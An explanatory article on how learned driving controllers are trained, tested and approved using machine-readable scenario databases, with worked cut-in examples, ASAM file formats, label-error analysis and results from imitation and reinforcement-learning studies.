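# Training and approving learned controllers on databases of machine-readable scenarios

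## Learned controllers, scenarios and approval before use

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions using a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. A training program fits the policy to data or simulation. Carmakers and technology companies use learned controllers in self-driving vehicles, and aviation has a counterpart in systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Before a learned controller goes into service, its developers train and test it on a database of situations that a computer can search and replay. Someone then signs a document that allows the machine to operate. This practice is most advanced in automated driving, which is also the source of most of its vocabulary.

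In a hand-written controller, an engineer spells out the rules. A cruise control, for example, might contain a line of code that applies the brakes when the gap to the car ahead falls below two seconds. A colleague can find that line, question the number and work out what the car will do at 1.9 seconds. A learned controller usually contains a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numerical weights a training program has adjusted until the results scored well. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes a braking rule that a colleague could check. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) states that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

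Learned controllers are hard to check with the usual methods for safety-critical software. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, relies on techniques such as source code review and tests that exercise all the code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that these do not apply to a neural network, because the source code no longer describes all of the system's behaviour. Inspecting the network by hand does not help much either, because a person can hardly judge what any single processing step contributes to the final result (*Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, 2021). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts this opacity as an obstacle to safety assurance in its own right.

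Mathematical proof is possible in some cases. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, first proved that a set of limits on braking and acceleration prevents collisions however long the trip lasts. They then checked two neural networks, trained on a simulated motorway, against those limits and found many situations in which the networks acted unsafely, partly because the simulator did not match the written specification. The method therefore catches faults that simulated driving can hide. But the proof covers only a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind, so it does not apply when a vehicle enters from the next lane.

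An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, must handle far more than driving in a single lane. Its developers learn how it behaves mostly by running it and recording what happens. Advocates of learned driving accept this. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) predicts that safety arguments will rest on a large and changing body of empirical evidence, much as they do in medicine. It leaves open whether similar methods would let developers revalidate a learned driver quickly.

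### From counting kilometres to testing by scenario

Driving a long way and counting what goes wrong provides little such evidence, because most kilometres are uneventful. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) accepts that ordinary road testing is necessary but finds that it does not effectively cover rare incidents in complex circumstances. Serious crashes are so infrequent per kilometre that a clean record over any practical distance is weak evidence about them. The record also applies only to the software version used in the test, and a retrained controller may behave differently.

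Developers therefore turned to scenarios. A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the actors and the conditions. A scenario test takes seconds or minutes, in simulation or on a closed course, and the tester decides what happens in it. If the controller fails, the developers can change the software and run the same situation again. They can also make the situation harder without putting anyone at risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that scenario testing is widely accepted as more effective and efficient than test driving in the field.

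That agreement has limits. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* surveys the many ways of producing test scenarios and finds that there is not yet a technical basis for judging how much each contributes to a sound safety assessment. It is clearer why scenarios expose faults quickly than how much passing them shows about safety. Distance driven also still plays a part in companies' decisions. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. One described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target, and another stressed how hard it is to know when there are enough road data. Driving on public roads also exposes the complete vehicle to encounters that a simulator may not represent, and it supplies much of the material for scenarios.

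Which scenarios matter depends on where the system is meant to work. Its operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic its makers designed it for. If that domain is motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h, a test with a pedestrian at a zebra crossing is of little use. Testers find relevant scenarios by searching a scenario database, a collection of scenarios with machine-readable labels. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four such databases, including Safety Pool and StreetWise. TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Op den Camp and de Gelder work, runs StreetWise.

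### One cut-in, from the recording to the signature

A car with recording equipment is travelling at 120 km/h on a Dutch motorway when a vehicle in the next lane moves in front of it. Engineers call this everyday event a cut-in. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) reports 6,316 cut-ins in a dataset covering more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km.

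The car's sensors log the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. Afterwards software or a technician finds the few seconds in which the other vehicle changed lane and attaches labels such as "cut-in", "motorway" and "dry road". The stored description can be very compact. Op den Camp and his co-authors use five numbers:

- the speed of the recording car when the scenario begins;
- the difference in speed between the two vehicles at that moment;
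- the average sideways speed of the vehicle that cuts in;
- the time headway when that vehicle starts to change lane, which is the gap expressed as the time the car behind needs to cover it;
- the distance between the two vehicles when the one cutting in starts to cross the lane marking.

With thousands of recordings, the database also shows how often each value occurs. The most common headway was 0.65 seconds in the Dutch data, about 22 metres at 120 km/h, and 0.85 seconds in the German data. Op den Camp and colleagues hesitate to draw conclusions from the difference, and the German figure is based on only 161 cut-ins. The values also depend on one another. Drivers who move in at a short headway tend to change lane more slowly, and those who move in at less than one second also tend to be going faster relative to the car behind than drivers who leave more room. A tester who varied each value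 separately would produce many cut-ins that rarely happen and would misjudge how often the dangerous ones occur.

The developers now divide the stored cut-ins into a training set and held-out scenarios, which they use only for testing. In one common training method, a simulator plays a cut-in, the controller responds, and a scoring rule rewards a safe gap and penalises a collision or needless hard braking. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, and repeats the cycle many times. The developers test on held-out scenarios because a trained model can overfit, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* explains as capturing details that are incidental to the training set. A controller may therefore score well on the training cut-ins mainly because it was trained on them.

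Testers also use a recorded cut-in as a pattern for new ones. They pick the scenarios that fall within the operating domain and draw new values from the recorded distributions. Suppose the vehicle in the original event cut in 22 metres ahead of another car and was 20 km/h slower. If neither driver reacts, they collide after almost four seconds. With half the gap and twice the speed difference, they collide after about one second. The test set needs mild versions as well as severe ones because, as Op den Camp and colleagues point out, a situation that is routine for one system can become critical for a system with a different design.

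The simulator runs each version and computes whether it ends in a crash and, if so, how much harm the crash does. It links models of the surrounding traffic, the sensors, the automated driving system, the vehicle and any human driver. An error in one of those models can turn a failure into a pass, so Op den Camp and de Gelder consider tests with a real vehicle, on a track or on the road, necessary to validate and complement the simulated results.

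Someone then has to decide which runs passed, and a crash does not always count as a failure. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a situation is foreseeable can depend on how often it occurs in the recordings. A collision is usually considered preventable if a capable, attentive human driver in the same position would have avoided it. A crash in the version with one second to spare may therefore count as unavoidable if such a driver would have crashed too, but a crash in the version with four seconds would be much harder to excuse.

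The marked results go into the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a specific requirement, such as the distance to keep from the vehicle ahead, Op den Camp and de Gelder want the safety case to list every test the manufacturer ran and whether the system passed. The tests based on the Dutch cut-in fill a few rows of that table. The manufacturer must also explain how it chose the tests, how much of the operating domain they cover and why its simulator can be trusted. It uses the safety case to decide whether the system is ready for outside assessment. The type-approval authority, the public body that gives permission before sale, then decides whether the system may go on the road.

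The safety case is gaining weight in law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, with the safety case at its centre. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules for approving vehicles are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated them on 30 July, and they count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. Approval under rules of this kind depends a good deal on the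 judgement of the people who prepare and read the safety case.

### The parties to a sign-off

A training technician labels scenarios, sets the training objective, runs the training or sorts the failures, and in a large company many people share that work. The company safety assessor checks the safety case for gaps. The company release board considers the assessor's findings and decides whether the system may leave development. An outside test body carries out or witnesses tests for the manufacturer or for an authority. The public authority gives permission before sale or, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can act afterwards if a vehicle breaks the rules.

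A public authority took this role in April 2026, when the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system. Global Times' *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026) quotes the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, as saying that the system had been tested for more than a year and a half on RDW's track and on public roads. Although the headline calls the system self-driving, RDW classes it as driver assistance, and the person at the wheel remains responsible and can correct a mistake. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its approval has to rest more heavily on the evidence collected beforehand.

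That evidence comes from a limited set of situations. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that a system may meet a virtually infinite number of scenarios in its lifetime, and Op den Camp and colleagues call the available databases, including StreetWise, "far from complete". A car can therefore meet a situation on the road that nobody has tested it for. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed also worry about this, and none of them reported an established method for telling when the scenarios cover enough. The sample is small (nine people, seven of them contacts of the researchers), but most of the nine work for very large manufacturers, which would have good reason to use such a method if they had one.

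Passing ten thousand cut-ins shows how a controller behaves in those cut-ins. What can we conclude from success on a finite list about situations that are not on it?

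## How scenarios are written, labelled and collected in databases

Engineers use the word "scenario" for descriptions at four levels of detail, so the number of situations that one scenario covers varies. The sentence "a car cuts in on the motorway" covers countless situations, while a file with the position of every vehicle at every moment covers only one.

### One cut-in at four levels

ASAM, an industry association that publishes file formats for vehicle simulation and testing, defines all four. Its *Scenario abstraction* defines a functional scenario as a description in ordinary language. For the Dutch cut-in, it might read, "On a motorway, a slower car pulls out from the right-hand lane, close in front of the car under test." A driver can understand this, but a computer cannot run it. Two test writers may also choose quite different distances for "close", and ASAM accepts that this step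 often depends on the writer's experience or interpretation.

An abstract scenario expresses the same intent in a formal language. It might require a road with at least two lanes and a second vehicle that starts in the lane to the right of the car under test, then changes lanes to end up in front of it. A computer can check whether a drive meets these conditions, although they don't specify a particular road, vehicle or speed.

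A logical scenario gives a range or a probability distribution for each parameter that is not yet fixed. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it. The ranges below are only examples. The headway in the last column, about 22 metres, is from the Dutch cut-in.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 100 to 130 km/h | 120 km/h |
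| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 40 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Average sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Headway when the lane change starts | 0.25 to 2.05 s | 0.65 s |

The table omits TNO's fifth number, the distance when the other car starts to cross the lane marking, because the other four nearly determine it. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car, 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of it, the car's side is 0.85 metres from the marking and reaches it after 0.85 seconds. If both cars hold their speed, the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres per second during that time, from 22 metres to about 17. A tester who entered 40 metres for the fifth number would therefore describe an impossible scenario. ASAM warns that logical scenarios can contain such impossible combinations of duration, distance and speed.

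Engineers also derive abstract scenarios from concrete ones. After a crash, they may have one concrete scenario and want to know what made it dangerous. They identify the relations that mattered, such as a slower car and a short gap, and write them as an abstract scenario from which a tool can produce many variants of the original.

### What the simulator reads

The simulator needs a road and a sequence of events, and ASAM keeps these in separate files. The road file uses the OpenDRIVE format. ASAM builds each road along a reference line, to which the lanes and the elevation profile are attached. A straight, two-kilometre carriageway with two lanes looks like this in shortened form:

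```xml
<road id="1" length="2000">
  <planView>
    <geometry s="0" x="0" y="0" hdg="0" length="2000"><line/></geometry>
  </planView>
  <lanes><laneSection s="0"><right>
    <lane id="-1" type="driving"><width sOffset="0" a="3.5"/></lane>
    <lane id="-2" type="driving"><width sOffset="0" a="3.5"/></lane>
  </right></laneSection></lanes>
</road>
```

Lane -1 is the left-hand lane, next to the reference line, and lane -2 is the right-hand lane. The file can also hold road markings, signals and junctions, but nothing that moves, according to ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenDRIVE.

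Traffic goes into a second file, in OpenSCENARIO XML. Its basic unit is the event, which pairs an action with the condition that triggers it. In the event below, again shortened, the other car moves into the lane of the car under test ("Ego") once the headway falls below 0.65 seconds, and it takes 3.5 seconds to do so:

```xml
<Event name="CutIn">
  <Action name="ChangeLane"><LaneChangeAction>
    <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="linear"
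                              dynamicsDimension="time" value="3.5"/>
    <LaneChangeTarget>
      <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
    </LaneChangeTarget>
  </LaneChangeAction></Action>
  <StartTrigger>
    <TimeHeadwayCondition entityRef="OtherCar" value="0.65" rule="lessThan"/>
  </StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The speeds and distances in a scenario matter as much as the manoeuvre. In ASAM's *Cut-in*, a worked example for users of the format, the car under test drives at 100 km/h and a second car approaches from 100 metres behind at 110 km/h. The second car overtakes and, after about 43 seconds, moves over when it is 20 metres ahead. Because it is faster, the gap then grows, and the car under test may not need to brake. This scenario and the Dutch one would both carry the label "cut-in".

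An OpenSCENARIO file specifies only part of a test. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML standard (version 1.4.0, May 2026) excludes pass/fail verdicts, models of driver behaviour and detailed vehicle dynamics from the standard's scope. The file can set the weather to rain, but the simulator determines how rain affects the cameras and tyres. The same file may therefore produce a crash in one simulator and a near miss in another.

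To run a logical scenario, the tester adds a file of parameter values. ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* allows fixed lists, ranges with a step width and random draws. With steps of 10 km/h for both speeds, 0.5 m/s for the sideways movement and 0.2 seconds for the headway, the table above yields 4 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 600 concrete scenarios. This grid treats the parameters as independent, but in real cut-ins they depend on each other. The tester can avoid assuming independence by listing complete sets of values taken from recordings.

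ASAM's second language, the OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), works with constraints. The author writes down what must be true of the scenario, and a tool finds drives that satisfy it. In the style of the tutorial published by ASAM, the cut-in could look like this, with "sut" for the system under test:

```
scenario sut.slow_car_cuts_in:
    other_car: vehicle
    do parallel(duration: [2s..6s]):
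        sut.vehicle.drive()
        other_car.drive() with:
            lane(side_of: sut.vehicle, side: right, at: start)
            lane(same_as: sut.vehicle, at: end)
            position([5m..70m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: start)
            speed([0kph..40kph], slower_than: sut.vehicle)
```

The tool can place this scenario on any suitable stretch of any map. If the results include too few cut-ins of some kind, the tester adds a constraint and runs the tool again. The standard does not prescribe how the tool chooses concrete scenarios, so the tool may produce one valid drive, a representative selection or a set chosen to meet a stated goal. Two tools can therefore turn the same text into different test sets, and repeating a test requires the concrete scenarios as well as the text.

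### Labels and their vocabularies

Each of these files carries labels so that users can find a scenario among thousands without reading them all. The labels are only useful if everyone uses the same words. ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for the operating domain, divided into scenery (such as road type and number of lanes), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as the surrounding traffic). ISO 34504 covers categories of scenarios, including what the vehicles do. A third ASAM format, OpenLABEL, stores the labels in a file that a database can read.

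*A Reproducible Reference Architecture for Automated Driving Scenario Databases* (2026), a design from the Basque research centre Vicomtech, separates labels that only name a concept, such as "cut-in", from labels that also carry a value, such as a headway of 0.65 seconds. A search can combine both kinds to find, for example, cut-ins on motorways with a headway below one second.

TNO's StreetWise arranges its labels in trees adapted from ISO 34504. Under "lateral activity" is "changing lane", and under that are "left" and "right", so a tester can search for all lane changes or only those to the left. According to *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), a scenario belongs to a category only if it has every label the category requires, and it can belong to several categories at once. In the paper's example, another vehicle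 overtakes a car in a tunnel, which counts as an overtaking scenario, a tunnel scenario and, a few seconds later, a cut-in.

### Where scenarios come from

The largest supply of everyday scenarios is recorded traffic. StreetWise processes it in five steps:

1. The recording car's software converts camera and radar signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading over time. This list takes up roughly a hundredth of the storage that the raw signals need.
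2. The satellite position links the drive to a map, which supplies the lanes and speed limits. Together with the time, it also lets TNO look up the weather in meteorological records.
3. Algorithms divide each road user's movement into activities, such as "keeping speed" or "changing lane".
4. Mining rules look for combinations of activities. For a cut-in, another vehicle must change lane and end up in front of the recording car.
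5. Software computes the parameters, attaches the labels and stores the result without the raw sensor data.

This method shows how often ordinary events happen, which matters for any estimate of risk. But a car with only forward-looking sensors will miss vehicles that cross from the side. Drones and roadside cameras fill some of these gaps at junctions, although each covers only one place. Some recorders save data only after a trigger such as hard braking, so they miss cut-ins to which the driver responded gently. Rare events are harder to capture. De Gelder and colleagues report that even after millions of kilometres of driving, it is not unusual to meet a scenario for the first time.

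Scenario writers can also reconstruct the movements in a crash from accident records, in which investigators describe the events that led to it, the conditions and often the injuries. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads verification and validation at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, also uses insurance claims to find patterns that lead to crashes or near misses (interviewed in James (2023), *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*). Accident records contain dangerous events that a fleet of recording cars might never record. But nearly all of these events involve human drivers, and an automated driving system may crash where a person would not. Accident reports also tend to be vague about the exact speeds and gaps that a concrete scenario needs.

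Experts can write scenarios that nobody has recorded. In what Khastgir calls hazard-based testing, analysts ask how a system's design could lead to a failure, then construct a situation that would provoke it. If a camera struggles with low sun, they might place the cut-in at dusk with the sun behind the other car. This method finds problems before anyone is hurt, but it does not show how often the situation occurs, and it depends on what the analysts can imagine. A learned controller has no written driving rules for analysts to search for weak points, but they can still examine the sensors, the interfaces and the operating domain.

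Algorithms can generate many more scenarios from those already written or collected. The simplest draw new parameter values at random, and others search for values that make the system fail. Generating drives from abstract scenarios takes more steps. One design first solves the constraints to get a rough plan of which vehicle is in which lane, then computes paths that real vehicles could follow, and finally checks that the finished drive still fits the description. An algorithm of this type can find a strange combination that no expert would have written. But it searches only among the roads, actors and manoeuvres in its model, and a failure it finds may never occur in real traffic.

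Another kind of generator is the generative world model, a neural network trained on driving recordings to produce new sensor data. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for several cameras at once, and the Waymo World Model (2026) produces lidar data as well. Developers can use such models to show a controller a cut-in in heavy snow without waiting for one to occur. The output looks realistic, but nothing in the model guarantees that it obeys physics or matches the request. If a technician requests a cut-in at a headway of 0.65 seconds and labels the video that way, someone still has to measure the gap in the video to check the label. A world model also doesn't measure how often its scenes occur on real roads.

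### The databases compared

Safety Pool, developed by WMG and the company Deepen AI, opened to the public in September 2022 with more than 250,000 scenarios. Brook-Jones (2022), in *Safety Pool grants public access to scenario database for automated vehicles*, reported that more than 450 organisations had enrolled and that Britain's type-approval authority was evaluating the database for its own work. The scenarios came in the ASAM formats OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE.

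Users of the restricted part of Safety Pool receive credits for submitting scenarios and exchange the credits for scenarios from other organisations. They cannot buy access with money. The operators score each contribution for validity and for how much it differs from the scenarios already in the database. This is a sensible way to collect variety, but the share of cut-ins in the database does not indicate their share on the road, because a company has little reason to submit its thousandth ordinary cut-in.

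For StreetWise, TNO extracts both common and critical events from continuous recordings, so users can estimate how often each occurs. They can access the data through a web interface or directly from their own test software. By 2024 TNO had described 67 scenario categories and could detect dozens automatically. These covered most of what happens on motorways, but urban traffic still needed many more.

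The size of a database is therefore a poor guide to its value. Safety Pool counts its contents in scenarios, while TNO reports progress in categories. CommonRoad, a research platform, offers more than 60,000 scenarios for comparing planning software. One logical cut-in with the ranges above could add 600 concrete scenarios to a database without adding a new kind of event. Khastgir says a large amount of content should not be the target. He also rejects one "golden set" for every system, because each system has a different design and operating domain.

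Some databases began as national projects. MUSICC, the Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, came from Britain's Department for Transport and Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, and was intended for certification. British officials presented it to the United Nations forum for vehicle rules in June 2019. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019), they proposed a catalogue for regulators that would be independent of industry's databases. The forum was still debating the idea in 2023. Connected Places Catapult's *Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* credits the project with contributing to the first version of OpenSCENARIO and to PAS 1883, a British vocabulary for operating domains.

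Japan has SAKURA and France has ADScene. A carmaker that wants to sell one system in all these markets has to work with several databases, each with its own structure and often limited to one region. The European SUNRISE project therefore built a federation layer, a common search interface. The tester describes the operating domain once, and the layer passes the query to each connected database, while the owners keep control of their data. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that a follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how complete the results are and a record of each search, so that an assessor can reconstruct it later. A shared interface does not correct the labels in the databases behind it, so a scenario that its owner has labelled wrongly stays hidden from every user of the network.

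### How one wrong label hides a scenario

Suppose a tester wants motorway cut-ins in rain with a headway below one second. The Dutch cut-in has a headway of 0.65 seconds, and the car recorded it during a local shower. But the nearest weather station reported no rain, so the software labelled it "dry".

In Vicomtech's design, the database first uses an index of labels to find the scenarios that carry the requested ones. It then checks values such as the headway and removes any scenarios that the curators have not published. The Dutch cut-in is excluded at the first step because the index does not list it under "rain", so the database never checks its short headway. The database does not open the scenario files during a search, so it cannot use the recording to correct the mistake.

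Other mistakes have the same effect. If someone stores the headway in milliseconds, as 650, the scenario passes the first stage but fails the second. A scenario also fails the second stage if a curator forgets to change its status from "draft" to "published". Wrongly labelling a scenario "rain" is less of a problem, because the scenario appears in the results and the tester may notice that the road is dry, whereas nobody looks at scenarios that are missing from the results.

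Small error rates add up when a category needs several labels. If each label is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, a scenario that needs five labels has all five right about 90% of the time, so about 96 of every 1,000 scenarios that belong in the category would be missing from it. In practice, errors are often not independent, which can be worse. If a weather station misses a shower, the recordings from every car that drove through that shower get the wrong label.

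Database operators can measure such errors by checking a sample by hand. Precision is the share of detected cut-ins that are real, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the software detects. For hidden scenarios, recall is the measure that matters. If the 6,316 cut-ins in the European recordings were all real and recall were 95%, another 330 or so would be missing. TNO rates the maturity of its categories on a five-step scale. A category at level 3 has working detection rules, but TNO compiles the first statistics on precision and recall only at level 4. Testers therefore need to know a category's level before relying on its counts. The published accounts of Safety Pool by James and Brook-Jones give the number of scenarios and the scoring rules, but no error rate for the labels.

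Automatic checks find only some mistakes. TNO verifies that every moment of a recording belongs to at least one scenario, which exposes gaps in the data, but this check can miss an unlabelled cut-in because the same seconds may still count as ordinary car-following. Software can also reject a file that breaks the rules of the format, but not one that follows the rules and has the wrong content. ASAM's own documentation contains an example. The code for a cut-in by an emergency vehicle accepts roads with two or more lanes, while the explanation below it gives "more than two". The code also gives the side as "right", while in the explanation the vehicle comes from the left. Both descriptions of the side can be correct if "right" means the direction of movement, but two technicians could easily label the same recording in opposite ways.

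A wrong label does the most harm when developers use the same search to fill the training set and the held-out set. If the search misses short-headway cut-ins in rain because they are mislabelled, the developers will train the controller without them and won't discover the gap in testing.

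## How a controller is trained on a scenario database

To train a controller on a whole database, a program repeats the cycle from the Dutch cut-in example, drawing new scenarios each time. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop step by step. The loop in the paper trains simulated road users for testing other vehicles, but the same steps can also train a controller for a real car.

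### One pass through the loop

The scenarios come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. Each recording lasts nine seconds and contains a map and the movements of the traffic, sampled ten times per second. The program draws 800 recordings at random and resets the simulator to the first moment of each, with every vehicle in its recorded position. Each vehicle's goal is its final position in the recording.

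At every step, the policy receives the vehicle's own speed, the layout of the road within 50 metres, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles in that range. It then chooses one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. The simulator advances all the vehicles by a tenth of a second, checks whether any vehicle has touched another or the edge of the road, and passes the new situation back to the policy.

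A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. The network also predicts how many points the vehicle will earn. The training program compares that prediction with the actual score and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. After two million steps, it draws another 800 recordings.

At first the vehicles move at random and crash often. After about two billion steps, which take a day on one graphics processor, nearly all of them reach their goals. With 10,000 scenarios in the training set, the program has by then drawn each one about 80 times. Training at this pace requires a very fast simulator. The one used here, which *GPUDrive* (2024) introduced, computes more than a million steps per second because it represents traffic as simple shapes on a map, without camera images.

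### Copying the recorded driver

The recordings also show what a human driver did, and the simplest way to train a controller is to copy those actions. In behaviour cloning, the program takes each recorded moment and raises the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action. It minimises this loss:

```
L(π) = E[k ~ q]  Σt  –log π(a_t | s_t)
```

Here k is a scenario, q is the distribution from which the program draws it, and E is the average over the scenarios drawn. At step t, s_t is the situation, a_t is the driver's action, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives that action. If the driver braked gently, that step adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave gentle braking a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01.

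Behaviour cloning needs no simulator, but small errors can build up. Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A controller that drifts slightly is therefore in a less familiar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 how bad this can get. As Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, summarise the result, the worst-case error of behaviour cloning grows with the square of the episode's length. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while the situation is familiar, and in the worst case gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step t then leads to T – t + 1 wrong steps in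 an episode of T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

```
ε × (T + (T–1) + ... + 1) = ε × T(T+1)/2
```

With ε = 0.001, an episode of 90 steps has at most 4.1 wrong steps on average, and one of 180 steps has at most 16.3, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the worst case. If errors did not compound, the limits would be 0.09 and 0.18. A controller that can steer back after a small error will do much better than the worst case, but it gets little practice at this from the recordings.

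Practice in a simulator helps limit a policy's errors. Bronstein and colleagues used adversarial imitation, in which the policy drives in simulation, a second network learns to distinguish its drives from human ones, and the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. Because the policy trains on situations that its own actions have produced, its worst-case error grows only in proportion to the episode's length.

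### Adding a reward

Imitation does not tell the controller why a collision is bad. Reinforcement learning does this with a reward, a number that the simulator computes at each step. The program maximises the average total over the scenarios it draws:

```
J(π) = E[k ~ q]  Σt  γ^t × r_t
```

The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash four seconds ahead counts about two-thirds as much as an immediate one.

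Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added the imitation and reward objectives together, with a weight λ on imitation. Their dataset covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The reward penalised only coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The controller had to learn everything else, such as a sensible speed, from the human examples.

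The table gives their results after training on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road. The last column compares how far the controller drove with how far the human driver did, over the ordinary mix of segments.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, ordinary mix | Distance compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
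| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method failed least often in the hardest segments. In the ordinary mix of segments, adversarial imitation did about as well and covered more distance. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerves and abrupt acceleration, which the reward did not discourage. The combined controller covered less distance than the human driver, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the controller less safe.

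### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

In the simulator that Lu and colleagues used, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the controller does. This keeps their behaviour human, but only while the controller drives much like the recorded driver.

Suppose the recording car in the Dutch cut-in only eased off the accelerator, and another car was following 22 metres behind at the same speed. A learned controller might instead brake at 4 m/s² for two seconds. The replayed car behind would not slow down and would hit it less than four seconds after the braking began. A real driver would probably have reacted, but the simulator counts a collision, and the training program makes firm braking less likely in a situation that may call for it.

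Replay can also make a risky action look safe. If a recorded driver slowed to let the recording car merge, the replayed driver will slow every time, even when the controller merges too early. The controller can then learn to merge without checking whether anyone is making room.

Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by hand, 40 from the combined method and 40 from adversarial imitation. In 15 of the combined method's 40 failures, a replayed road user ran into the controller's car because the car was no longer at its recorded position. Adversarial imitation had only 6 such cases because it stayed closer to the recorded drives. The failure rates in the table therefore include some crashes that the simulator caused.

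Bronstein and colleagues retested two of their controllers after replacing some of the replayed vehicles with reactive ones. The failure rate fell from 3.1% to 2.1% for one controller and from 3.3% to 3.05% for the other, although the second test used busier scenarios. Replay had apparently not understated the controllers' failure rates. But the reactive vehicles ran on a network with the same design as the controllers, trained in the same way, and may have been easier to drive among than human drivers.

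In self-play, the method Cornelisse and colleagues used, one policy drives every vehicle, so they all react to one another. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves. But the vehicles can develop habits that human drivers do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people.

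Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found such a habit. They trained a controller by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When they hid the line from the controller, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Two copies of this controller can settle who goes first, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

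### Which scenarios the program draws

Both objectives are averages over q, so q determines how much a mistake in each scenario counts in training. If the program draws uniformly from ordinary recordings, it mostly draws uneventful driving. Bronstein and colleagues examined a random sample of their data and estimated that in half of it, only the recording car was moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

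If one recording in 10,000 contains a certain dangerous event, the event turns up about once every 12 or 13 batches of 800 recordings. A controller that crashes every time it meets that event adds only 0.01 percentage points to its average failure rate. Training can lower the average more by making the controller slightly better at handling something common.

The obvious remedy is to draw hard scenarios more often, but this requires finding them among millions. Bronstein and colleagues trained a model to score the difficulty of recorded drives. It learned from simulations in which Waymo's engineers had tested earlier planning software on such recordings. About 5,600 of these simulations had a collision or near miss, and 80,000 did not. The researchers then used the model's scores to sort more than five million ten-second segments into ten equal groups and trained controllers on different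 selections of segments.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Distance compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 82% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78% |
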